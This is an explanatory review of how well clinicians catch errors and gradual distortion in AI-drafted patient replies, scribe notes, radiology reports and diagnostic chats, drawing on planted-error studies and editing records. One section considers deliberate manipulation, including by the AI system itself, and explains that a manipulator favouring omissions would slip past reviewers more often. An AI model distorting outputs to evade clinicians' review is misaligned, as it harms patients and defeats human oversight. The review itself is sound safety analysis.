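# Can clinicians detect gradually manipulated AI outputs in real workflows?

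## What are clinicians asked to check, and what is gradual distortion?

AI language models now draft some of the text that doctors and nurses used to write themselves, including replies to patients' messages, consultation notes and radiology reports. Some also interview patients and propose a diagnosis. In most of these cases, a clinician has to read the output before it is used. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, says the clinician's role is changing from making decisions to reviewing them, with the clinician as "the final filter". It adds that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers.

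How well clinicians' review works depends on what it has to catch. A note that names the wrong leg is a different problem from a series of changes that each look harmless but together delay a patient's next scan by nine months. Most experiments on clinicians' review have used single errors, so the evidence applies far more directly to mistakes like the wrong leg than to gradual changes.

### Four review tasks

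The simplest task is checking a reply to a patient. A patient asks about a test or a prescription through the hospital's online portal, and the electronic health record passes the message to a language model, typically with a few details such as age, allergies and the last clinic note. When the clinician opens the message, an AI draft (text that an AI system writes for a clinician to check, edit and sign or send) is waiting, and the clinician can start from it or from a blank page. The clinician can compare the draft with the patient's message, so a reply that misreads the question is fairly easy to spot. It is harder to judge whether the advice fits this patient, because the clinician has to check the record, much of which the model never received. The clinician doesn't formally sign the reply, but sending it makes it the clinician's own advice.

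*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* gives an example, translated from Dutch, of a patient who was going to send in a stool sample after having norovirus. The draft advised waiting until three weeks had passed, and the clinician's reply advised four. Both figures look reasonable, so a reviewer who checked only for things that looked wrong would have had no reason to change the draft.

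An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In the typical visit that KFF Health News describes, the patient gives verbal permission, a phone records the conversation, and the software organizes it into the usual structure of a note, leaving out small talk but keeping details such as a relative's recent cancer diagnosis. The doctor reviews and signs the note later. Some products can also produce referral letters, clinical codes and suggested actions, according to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, and these need checking too. The note is more than a tidied transcript. *Clinician as editor* (2024), an essay in *The Lancet*, points out that a scribe groups problems and composes a narrative of the visit, much as a clinician would, and that a note that already seems complete is hard to resist.

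A clinician can check the note against the recording, the transcript and their memory of the visit. Memory fades over a day of appointments. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* allows an organisation to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, unless it needs them to monitor the tool. Deleting them removes the best means of finding out later that the note was wrong.

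Signing a note mostly means taking responsibility for it, and doesn't show how closely the signer read it. The same guidance makes the user accountable for whatever enters the record and asks for a check every time. A physician quoted in the American Medical Association's *Using health AI in the exam room* says more bluntly that "100% of the responsibility is on the physician who signs the note". For Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, CMS's *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024) defines a handwritten signature as a mark signifying "knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation". LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements* reports a July 2025 revision that requires a clinician's signature to authenticate AI-transcribed records.

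Of the four tasks, reviewing draft radiology reports gives clinicians the best source to check against, because the images stay on the screen and do not depend on the AI system's account of them. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes the process for plain X-rays in a 12-hospital system. As soon as the images are complete, a server sends them to a model, along with one earlier study for comparison and basic facts such as the reason for the examination. Within seconds, a draft appears in the radiologist's usual reporting software. The radiologist reads the images, corrects the draft and finalises it, as a senior radiologist would with a trainee's report. The check is weakest for comparisons over time, because to verify the word "unchanged" the radiologist has to open the older images, perhaps including some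 that the model never received. Other clinicians then decide on treatment from the final report and may never look at the images.

In the last task, called asynchronous oversight, a clinician reviews an AI system's consultation with a patient after it has ended and before the patient gets advice. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind built around AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot from Google, and tested with actors playing the patients. AMIE takes the history by text chat and is instructed not to give individual medical advice. It then writes a structured note (what the patient reported, what someone observed or measured, an assessment, a plan) and a draft message to the patient. The overseeing doctor sees the transcript, note and message side by side, can edit the note and message, and then either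 signs off or asks for a follow-up consultation. Signing off releases a diagnosis and a plan to someone the doctor has not spoken to. The doctor's main source is the transcript, which contains only the patient's answers to the questions AMIE asked.

Other versions give clinicians more to check against. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), clinicians received the transcript and summary of a real patient's chat with AMIE before an urgent care appointment, so they could ask the patient the same questions again. The street medicine programme described in Fierce Healthcare's *Akido Labs, partners launch AI-powered street medicine program in Bay Area* is an intermediate case. A medical assistant meets the patient and follows the software's prompts, and a licensed provider, who may oversee a team of assistants, approves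 the diagnosis and treatment plan. The provider also gets a log of justifications, which helps them follow the reasoning but is not an independent source, because the same software writes both the log and the diagnosis.

### Gross errors, subtle errors and gradual distortion

A gross error is one that a competent reader would recognise from the page or from ordinary knowledge of the patient. A subtle error is a single mistake that looks like something a correct draft could contain. *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* (Bala, 2026) describes real cases from a pilot at University of California, Davis Health. One scribe's note listed diabetes for a patient who did not have it, and another gave the wrong dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. A doctor who had just seen the patient would probably notice the false diagnosis. But a wrong dose can look plausible, and to catch it the doctor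 has to remember the right one or look it up.

These labels describe how visible an error is, not how harmful it is. Radiologists grading reports for Huang and colleagues counted a finding as critical if reporting it wrongly would change the patient's immediate care. An error can easily be both critical and subtle. Omissions are especially likely to be subtle, since no wrong words appear on the page.

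Gradual distortion is a series of changes, each too small to look wrong alone, that together alter what a reader would conclude or do. In an invented example, a scan shows a small nodule in a man's lung, and the radiologist recommends another scan in three months. The clinic note has "repeat scan in 3 months", but an AI draft of the letter to his family doctor changes this to "3 to 4 months". The software builds the next note partly from that letter and writes "around 4 months". A reply to the patient gives "4 to 6 months", a later summary gives "at least 6 months", and the one after that gives "6 to 12 months". The last note lists the nodule for a scan at 12 months.

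Each clinician who signed one of these texts compared it at most with the previous version, and the two were close to paraphrases. Nobody decided to wait a year. A doctor new to the case would see nothing odd in the final note, because twelve months is an ordinary interval for some nodules. Only the original report shows that the interval has quadrupled. That report is a fixed baseline, an unchanging reference for checking each new output.

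### Where distortion can build up

In the invented case, the changes passed from one text to the next. This is plausible because drafting software often takes earlier notes as input. The investigational product described in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company announcement, drafts radiology reports partly from prior reports. If a doctor misses a small error and signs the draft, the error can become source material for a later one. A reviewer who checks the new draft against the record will then find that the two agree.

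Distortion can also build up inside one document if an AI system edits it repeatedly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested language models on long series of edits to files from 52 professional domains, including coding and music notation, and describes errors that compound silently. This supports the general worry about repeated editing. It is weaker support for gradual distortion, which requires many mild errors, because the errors it found were few and severe and no clinicians reviewed the text.

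Distortion can also build up over the turns of a conversation. The AMIE version that Vedadi and colleagues tested keeps a running summary of the patient's story and bases each reply partly on it. If "some chest tightness on stairs" becomes "breathless on stairs" in the summary, the next questions may be about the lungs, and the patient's honest answers will fill the transcript with lung symptoms. False content could enter in other ways too.

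Gradual distortion is hardest for an individual reviewer to detect when it occurs across patients rather than within one patient's record. Software that tends to recommend three months in the spring might, after an update or a change in the patients it serves, lean towards four in the summer and six by winter. Each patient gets one recommendation, and each recommendation looks normal. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, draws a similar contrast between explicit contradictions, which clinicians can recognise at the bedside, and estimates that grow less reliable across a whole group of patients, which can go unnoticed in routine use. NHS England asks organisations to monitor scribes over time using their own data, separate from the manufacturer's. A clinician who checks one note at a time cannot see how the outputs change across patients.

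### Faults, drift and manipulation

The interval in the nodule example could have changed for different reasons. The model may have paraphrased loosely, which is a fault, or an update may have changed its usual behavior, which is drift. Someone may also have altered its instructions to delay expensive scans. That would be manipulation, which is distortion that a person or the AI system itself causes on purpose. The clinician sees "around 4 months" in every case, so studies of accidental errors are relevant to manipulation too. Clinicians who overlook an accidental wrong dose will also overlook the same wrong dose in the same draft if someone put it there deliberately.

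The inference is weaker when the manipulator can choose which kind of error to introduce. Suppose kind *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of accidental errors, and reviewers miss it with probability *m*ᵢ. The miss rate for accidental errors, meaning the share of erroneous outputs that a reviewer lets through without adequate correction, is then the weighted average Σ *p*ᵢ*m*ᵢ. A manipulator who knows which kind has the highest *m*ᵢ can use it every time. In a hypothetical case where reviewers miss 20% of wrong drug names and 80% of omissions, and accidental errors are split evenly between the two, the miss rate is 50% for accidental errors but 80% for a manipulator who only deletes information.

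A real manipulator would have less freedom than this, because the errors must serve some purpose, and the errors that serve it may not be the hardest to see. Errors with a consistent purpose also push many outputs in the same direction, and an audit of the whole set might detect that pattern even if no single reviewer could. Clinicians would probably still miss a larger share of a skilled manipulator's errors than of accidental ones, but studies of accidental errors can't show how much larger.

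### Terms for the ways review fails

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. For example, a doctor might see a penicillin allergy in the record and still send the drafted advice to take amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. AHRQ associates this bias particularly with time pressure and heavy workload, which AI drafting is meant to relieve.

Automation complacency is reduced checking of a machine that has usually been right. For example, a doctor might stop opening the transcript after two hundred accurate notes. The doctor then never sees the evidence against a draft, even if it is one click away. In automation bias, the doctor has the evidence but gives it too little weight.

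Vigilance decrement is a fall in detection as time spent on a monitoring task grows. For example, a radiologist might notice a missing finding at nine in the morning but overlook a similar one three hours into the list. AHRQ also uses the term for complacency, which comes from the AI's record of reliability rather than time on the task. It helps to separate the two because a reviewer could suffer from either without the other.

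Anchoring is the tendency for people's judgements to stay close to the first figure, finding or draft they see. For example, a radiologist who would have measured a nodule at 9 mm might read "6 mm" in the draft and settle on 7 mm. In gradual distortion, the anchor can move too, because each signed version becomes the starting point for the next.

Sensitivity is the share of true problems that are flagged, and specificity is the share of sound cases that are left unflagged. The X-ray system of Huang and colleagues also had a silent alarm for unexpected collapsed lungs. Of 97,651 X-rays, 33 met the researchers' definition of an urgent case, and the system flagged 24 of them, a sensitivity of 72.7%. Its other 54 flags were among the remaining 97,618 X-rays, which gives a specificity of 99.9%. Most of the flags fell outside the target group because urgent cases were so rare, though many of those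 54 X-rays did show a collapsed lung of some kind. The same measures apply to a human reviewer, who would have perfect sensitivity but zero specificity if they rejected every draft.

### How a planted-error study works

Nobody can directly count the errors that reviewers miss in ordinary practice, because missed errors go unrecorded. Researchers therefore prepare realistic cases with AI drafts, insert known mistakes into some of the drafts, and ask clinicians to review them all as they would at work. They then judge whether each mistake remains in what the clinician sent or signed, and calculate a miss rate. If they also randomly assign clinicians to different conditions, such as two versions of the screen, they can tell whether the condition changed the miss rate.

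The miss rate in such a study could be lower or higher than in a clinic. Volunteers may read more carefully than they would on a busy afternoon, and they have little chance to grow complacent when a session contains many errors. But the patients are usually invented, so a doctor who reads a false diagnosis of diabetes can't remember that the patient doesn't have it, and no real patient will be harmed if the doctor skims. Researchers also need errors that graders will agree are errors, so they probably choose clear mistakes over debatable ones.

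Sánchez puts simulated reading experiments in a lower class of evidence, good for generating hypotheses. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* likewise treats an AI tool's success at finding errors inserted into radiology reports as a benchmark result that does not show fewer errors in live reporting.

Gradual distortion is also difficult to test because a single planted error doesn't reproduce a series of changes. Researchers would have to plant the whole sequence, from three months to twelve, show the versions to the same clinicians over days or weeks, and give only some of them the original report for comparison.

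## How often do clinicians catch errors planted in AI text?

In the planted-error experiment closest to everyday work, primary care doctors let through about two thirds of the faulty AI drafts they reviewed. Doctors in some other experiments caught more than 80% of errors. The experiments differed in the kind of error, how common errors were and whether the doctors knew to look for them, so no single miss rate describes clinicians in general.

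### The portal-message simulation

Biro and colleagues, from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory, published the experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PcMED Project's summary for clinicians, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each physician read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and edited the drafts before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained an error.

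Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four flawed drafts. One had a typo in a medication's name. Another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third failed to treat a patient's signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. The last offered general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood that needs emergency treatment.

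In epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians did not adequately address each error. The average physician missed 66.6% of the four faulty drafts. Only one physician corrected all four, so the other 19 "sent" at least one reply containing an error.

Physicians probably missed the error in the ketoacidosis draft most often. Only five of the 20 flagged it, and its 15 misses are the top of the range. The overall average implies about 13 misses for each of the other drafts. But a gap of two physicians is too small to show that one error was harder to catch than another. With a sample of 20, 13 misses are compatible with a true miss rate between about 43% and 82%.

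Surprisingly, physicians caught the typo about as rarely as the two missed emergencies, even though spotting a misspelled drug name takes no clinical reasoning. Some may have overlooked it, as people often do with typos, and others may have noticed it but thought it harmless. Catching the missed emergencies required more thought, but the evidence was in the patient's message. Of the four errors, the vaccine advice is the closest to drift, because it had once been correct. It did not conflict with the patient's message, so physicians had to know the current guidance or look it up to catch the error.

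Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft without changing a word. Since 13 to 15 missed each error, between four and eight physicians edited each draft but left the error in. They may have improved the tone or added a detail about an appointment. An edit is therefore weak evidence that the clinician checked the part that mattered.

In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trustworthy, 75% safe to use and 70% accurate, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload. Despite the miss rate, these opinions were not far off for the set as a whole, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted errors. A physician can correctly judge that the drafts are usually good and still fail to recognise a dangerous one.

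Biro and colleagues offer several explanations. One is automation complacency, since most of the drafts were sound. Physicians may have stopped considering other diagnoses once they saw a plausible answer. The researchers also cite burnout and workload, suggesting that overstretched physicians may eagerly adopt anything that promises relief. The results fit all of these explanations. Placing the same error early in the session for some physicians and late for others could test for complacency.

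The experiment also had no group that wrote replies without AI, so it can't show how many of the misses the drafts caused. A physician writing without a draft might also have given outdated vaccine advice or mistaken the child's vomiting for a stomach bug. Biro and colleagues measured how often review failed to remove an error, which is the figure that matters to a hospital relying on review as its safeguard.

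### Replies that resemble the draft

Chen, Bitterman and colleagues published an earlier simulation in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2024, which suggested that AI drafts influence what doctors write. They wrote 100 questions from invented cancer patients, and six radiation oncologists answered questions both on their own and with drafts from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The errors in the drafts were GPT-4's own, not planted by the researchers.

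The oncologists judged 58% of the drafts safe to use without edits and 7.7% a safety risk if left unedited, according to Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs*, a summary by the research group. The medical facts in the drafts were mostly right. The errors concerned the patient's overall condition and its urgency, as they did in Biro's blood clot and ketoacidosis drafts.

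Replies that oncologists wrote with AI help were more like the AI drafts than like the replies they wrote without it. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which covers 23 studies of AI-drafted replies, notes that the drafts were longer than the unassisted replies and had more patient education and less direct instruction. The assisted replies were also longer, and they became more consistent with one another. The research group took this as early evidence of anchoring and asked whether clinicians will come to adopt the model's reasoning as well as its wording.

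The study shows that the draft changed the content of the oncologists' replies, but it doesn't give a miss rate. An oncologist may keep most of a draft because it is good, so a reply that resembles the draft isn't necessarily worse.

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, measured how closely physicians' edited notes resembled AI drafts and how good the notes were. Six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand. After an hour's break, they wrote notes for the same cases by editing AI drafts. On a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1, the edited notes scored 0.83 against the drafts and 0.69 against the physician's own handwritten notes. Three other physicians, who didn't know how each note had been written, then graded all the notes for correctness on a five-point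 scale. The handwritten notes scored 4.20, the edited notes 4.38 and the untouched drafts 4.45. Staying close to the draft made the notes better on average. Editing may have made the drafts slightly less correct, but that difference was no longer significant when Song and colleagues counted only each grader's first 50 cases.

The drafts also contained one outright fabrication, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. That is a much better result than in Biro's simulation, but it comes from one error, and the physicians had already written a note about the same patient that day.

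Song and colleagues also found omissions in six drafts. They checked the handwritten notes for the missing items and found that the physicians had left out the same item in 21 of 36 cases. They concluded that these items were probably not critical to safety. The overlap also makes it less likely that a physician would put a missing item back, since physicians often hadn't thought it worth writing down.

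### Flawed advice and trained doctors

Clinicians also use AI text as diagnostic advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested what happens when some of that advice is wrong. They ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

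Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional references and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For 22 of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. The other 22 got recommendations without these errors. The errors were meant to be subtle but identifiable by a trained doctor, according to *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry.

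The main outcome was a score for diagnostic reasoning. Under the team's preregistered plan, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify* (2025), physicians earned points for naming up to three plausible diagnoses, citing findings for and against each, choosing the best one and proposing sensible next steps. Graders did not know which group a physician belonged to.

Physicians who got error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who got flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 11.6 points. The trial's main result is a gap of 14.0 points, after a statistical model adjusted for other influences on the scores. With only 22 physicians in each group, random assignment can still leave one group stronger by chance. Because the gap grew after adjustment, the group with flawed advice probably had a slight advantage on the factors in the model. The 95% confidence interval runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points, so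 the trial gives strong evidence that flawed advice lowered scores but only a rough estimate of how much.

The 14-point gap is also an average over six cases, and in three of those both groups had sound advice. If the whole gap came from the three flawed cases, it was about 28 points on those. It may have been larger among physicians who read the advice, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for practitioners. The physicians' first-choice diagnoses were right 90.5% of the time with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

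Both groups had the same training, so the gap shows that training did not fully protect physicians from flawed advice. One likely reason is that doctors who have been taught that a fluent answer may be wrong still have to identify which answers are wrong. To do that, they must work through the case independently and compare the results, which takes up much of the time the advice was supposed to save. Ignoring all the advice would not have helped much either, because half of the advice in the flawed group was sound and physicians would have lost its benefit.

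The physicians also had good reason to rely on the model. The same team had earlier run a trial with 58 physicians who had the same amount of training. According to LUMS, the Lahore university where the team is based, those who used GPT-4o scored 71%, against 43% for those with conventional online resources. A doctor who has learned that the tool usually helps will tend to follow it even when it is wrong. Sánchez suggests that fluent, assured language may also make people more inclined to accept AI output, but notes that the studies in that review did not test this directly.

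Training may still have reduced the harm. Qazi and colleagues had no group of untrained physicians, so they could not measure its effect. A trial could do so by comparing how much flawed advice, relative to sound advice, lowers the scores of trained and untrained doctors. If scores fell by 25 points among untrained doctors and 14 among trained ones, for instance, training would have prevented 11 points of the loss. In a 2026 follow-up by the same team, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, cues about the accuracy of the advice raised trained physicians' scores by 7.6 points, so training had left room for improvement.

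The main trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed set was worse than no advice. Other studies suggest that wrong advice can be. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct advice raised the chance of an accurate decision about tenfold, while incorrect advice pushed accuracy below the level that people reached unaided. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a study in which systematically biased image-reading AI had a similar effect. The title of a study of cited sources, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), describes the same mixture of benefit and harm. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions helped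 less-experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the gain.

### When doctors know there are errors to find

The physicians in Biro's simulation were editing replies, and those in Qazi's trial were diagnosing patients. Doctors whose only task is to find errors seem to catch more of them.

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) introduced a collection of clinical texts for testing whether AI models can find medical mistakes. Two doctors did the same task for comparison. About half the texts contained one planted error, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug, and the rest were correct. One doctor correctly judged whether a text contained an error 79.6% of the time, and the other 71.6%. Someone who flagged every text would have scored about 51%. The doctors' wrong answers could be either missed errors or false alarms, so these scores don't give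 their miss rates. If the doctors' texts had the same mix as the full test set, they missed at most about 40% and 55% of the planted errors.

Radiologists did even better at proofreading. The review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment in which Gertz and colleagues planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right mix-ups in 200 reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and a group of attending radiologists and residents caught 80.0%.

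Review can also remove most errors when they are frequent and obvious. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Software that mishears words often produces nonsensical sentences that catch a reader's attention, but language models rarely do. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to find.

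The lack of a warning may partly explain why Biro's physicians missed so many errors. But the errors also differed between the studies, and a "left" that should be "right" is easier to check than a missed emergency. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give the same drafts to doctors with and without a warning.

### How the designs compare

| Experiment | Reviewers | How common errors were | Task | Result |
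|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care physicians | 4 of 18 drafts | Edit and send replies | Missed 66.6% of faulty drafts |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians, 22 with flawed advice | 3 of 6 cases in the flawed group | Diagnose, with optional advice | Scores 14 points lower with flawed advice |
| Song and colleagues | 6 emergency physicians | 1 fabrication in 50 drafts | Edit discharge notes | 1 of 6 left the fabrication in |
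| Ben Abacha and colleagues | 2 doctors | About half of the texts | Search for errors | Right about 79.6% and 71.6% of texts |

All the samples are small. Qazi's trial supports the firmest conclusion, because random assignment makes it likely that the flawed advice caused the lower scores. But it measured a difference in scores, which can't be converted into a share of errors caught. Biro's study did measure a miss rate, but used only four errors. A different four could have given a very different rate, even with more physicians.

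What a doctor has to do probably matters more than how long they have to do it. Qazi's physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, more than many doctors can give to a patient message, and the flawed advice still misled them. Song's physicians took a median of 32 seconds to edit a note, less than half the time they needed to write one by hand, and most of them caught the fabrication. A doctor can remove a splint that nobody applied with one deletion, but a doctor who doubts a diagnosis has to find a better one.

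Clinicians also missed errors when they had the source available. Qazi's physicians had the full written case, and Biro's had the patient's message. In the real hospital notes that Ben Abacha and colleagues used, every planted error contradicted at least two other parts of the same note. In a clinic, the doctor often has to open an old letter or laboratory result to find the evidence, so the experiments may make review look easier than it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

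The AI models in these studies are old by the standards of late 2026. Chen and Bitterman's team used GPT-4, Qazi's used GPT-4o, and Song's used a small model built on Meta's Llama 3. Newer models write better drafts. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate replies to 51 messages without knowing the source of each reply. Drafts by software from Epic, a large electronic health records supplier, averaged 2.95 out of 5, compared with 4.27 for a system based on GPT-4.1 and 4.39 for one based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The clinicians also expected the newer drafts to need less editing.

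Better models should make fewer errors, but clinicians won't necessarily catch a larger share of those that remain. The model's age has little to do with how hard a planted error is to see. A newer model may also surround its mistakes with more convincing text, and its better record may make clinicians more complacent.

### From test sets to practice

An enriched test set is one that contains more errors than reviewers would normally meet. Researchers need enriched sets because otherwise each doctor would have to read hundreds of drafts before meeting a handful of errors. The miss rate from such a set is only part of what a hospital needs to know. If *e* is the share of drafts with a serious error and *m* is the miss rate, then the number of faulty replies that reach patients per 1,000 drafts is

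1,000 × *e* × *m*.

In Biro's study, 4 of 18 drafts contained errors (*e*) and physicians missed about two-thirds of them (*m*), which gives 148 missed errors per 1,000 drafts. If only 1% of real drafts had a serious error, the same miss rate would give about 7 per 1,000. Even if physicians missed 90% of these rarer errors, the number would rise only to 9. Predicting how many patients will receive bad advice therefore requires measuring how often the software makes serious errors as well as how often physicians miss them.

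That rate may be higher than it appears. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues found fabricated content in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes. They judged 44% of the fabrications serious enough to affect diagnosis or management. If such errors fell at random, about one in eight 20-sentence notes would contain a serious fabrication. That is a little over half the rate in Biro's simulation, which was 22% of drafts. The estimate is crude, because errors probably cluster in certain notes and because the 1.47% figure pools 18 experimental set-ups, some presumably less accurate than any system a hospital would buy.

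The miss rate could also be higher or lower in practice, as with any planted-error study. At work, clinicians have the further option of ignoring a bad draft. In the live pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used only about 12% to 36% of drafts, so they may discard some bad drafts without editing them.

Data from hospitals have not yet settled how often clinicians catch errors in AI text. *From authoring to editing*, a 2026 article on how trainees should use ambient scribes, points out that studies of scribes in use have mostly measured time and workload, and do not measure whether clinicians catch errors in the notes.

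The experiments support a more limited prediction that competent doctors who are willing to review AI text will miss some serious errors, including ones they know enough to recognise. Nineteen of Biro's 20 physicians missed at least one such error within 18 messages. A hospital that plans on near-perfect review has no experimental support, whatever the exact miss rate on its own wards.

The prediction is much weaker for gradual distortion, because all of these experiments tested single errors. In the invented nodule case, the recommended interval grew from three months to twelve in six steps. If each of six clinicians had an independent one-in-three chance of noticing a change, as Biro's miss rate would suggest, the chance that all six missed it would be (2/3)⁶, or about 9%. But a change from "3 months" to "3 to 4 months" is much harder to notice than an untreated emergency. If clinicians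 missed each small step 95% of the time, the chance that nobody noticed would be about 74%. The clinicians' chances aren't really independent either, since each starts from text that a colleague has already approved.

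## What do real editing records show about clinicians' review?

In ordinary practice, clinicians change most of the AI notes they sign, and many of the changes concern clinical facts such as doses, symptoms and tests. Researchers can see these changes because hospitals and software companies often keep both the AI draft and the final note. These records have an advantage over planted-error experiments because the patients and the time pressure are real. But they don't show what share of errors clinicians catch, because the researchers who compared the two versions didn't check the final notes for errors.

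### Errors and edits in a pilot of 7,545 notes

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at University of California, Davis Health used an ambient scribe to draft 7,545 clinic notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked the physicians to rate some of the drafts for errors. The scribe's vendor separately supplied figures on how much the physicians had edited the drafts.

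Technical problems limited the note-by-note editing figures to 960 notes. The vendor counted every word a physician added, deleted or substituted, and divided the total by the length of the final note. By this measure, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Specialty may explain some of that spread. The median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in ear, nose and throat medicine, though the second figure comes from only 21 notes.

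The physicians rated 356 drafts of their own patients' notes, typically about four hours after the visit. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts, invented content in 11.5%, and details from the visit that the scribe had got wrong or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. They also rated the harm each error could do if left uncorrected. In 19 drafts (5.3%), at least one error scored 4 or 5 out of 5. One error rated 5 was the omission of a CT scan the doctor had discussed. If the rate was the same across the whole pilot, about 400 drafts contained an error this serious.

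Some of the milder errors look like single steps in a gradual distortion. One draft told a patient to have blood drawn in a week, when the doctor had meant a week before the next appointment. In another, a conditional instruction about continuing a medicine became "take for one month". Physicians gave both errors a rating of 2. Both instructions read normally, and either might do little harm alone, like each change of interval in the nodule example. Taylor and colleagues rated each note separately, so they could not tell whether such changes build up in a patient's record.

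The true error rates were probably higher, because the physicians relied largely on memory and might have overlooked the same errors when rating drafts as when signing them. Biro, who also led the portal-message simulation, used a stricter method in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (2025). Medical residents and researchers read scripts based on 11 real visits aloud to two commercial scribes, and the residents then checked the drafts for errors. They found 127 errors across 31 of the 44 drafts (70%), whereas physicians at UC Davis reported an error of any kind in 32% of drafts. Missed errors may explain some of this gap, but not all of it, because the products and the definitions of error also differed.

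Taylor and colleagues did not score the signed notes, so nobody knows whether the physicians corrected the serious errors in the 19 drafts. Physicians reported no errors in 68% of the rated drafts and left only 14.9% of notes unedited. These figures don't show whether the unedited notes were all correct or whether some of them contained these serious errors.

### What clinicians change

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Irvine, compared drafts with final versions for 200 notes by 73 clinicians, who used two commercial scribes, in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* They identified 713 edited passages and labelled what changed in each. Tests, procedures or orders were involved in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medications in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Changes of terminology (11.6%) and style (7.2%) were much less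 common. Every note in the sample had been edited, so these figures describe the kinds of edits clinicians make, not how often they make them.

Many of the edits changed small, plausible details. One changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID", a normal way to write a twice-daily dose of the epilepsy drug. Clinicians also changed a hospital admission to an emergency department visit, and revised which side of the body a problem was on. These edits are good evidence that clinicians at least sometimes read drafts closely. But Guo and colleagues had no recordings, so they couldn't confirm that the draft was wrong or that the edit was right. They also couldn't count the errors that clinicians left uncorrected.

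Clinicians also reorganised the drafts by turning long paragraphs into lists or numbered plans, moving surgical history under its own heading and cutting repeated text. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined a larger Irvine data set of 71,173 note sections. Everyday health terms fell by 28.1% between draft and final note, and clinical terms by 29.1%. Clinicians were mostly shortening the drafts, which can remove errors but also correct details that a later reader needs.

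*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 Irvine clinicians about why they edited the drafts. Accuracy was a common reason. For example, one draft gave a patient the transplant history of their spouse, who was also in the conversation. Clinicians also made edits that had little to do with errors, such as adding detail to satisfy billing rules and insurers, and rewriting passages that sounded like a transcript.

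In the interviews, one clinician complained, "I say 'possibly this'… and the AI writes it as if it's definitive". Another had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" as legal protection. So when a clinician adds "likely" to a draft, the edit may be a correction or a legal precaution.

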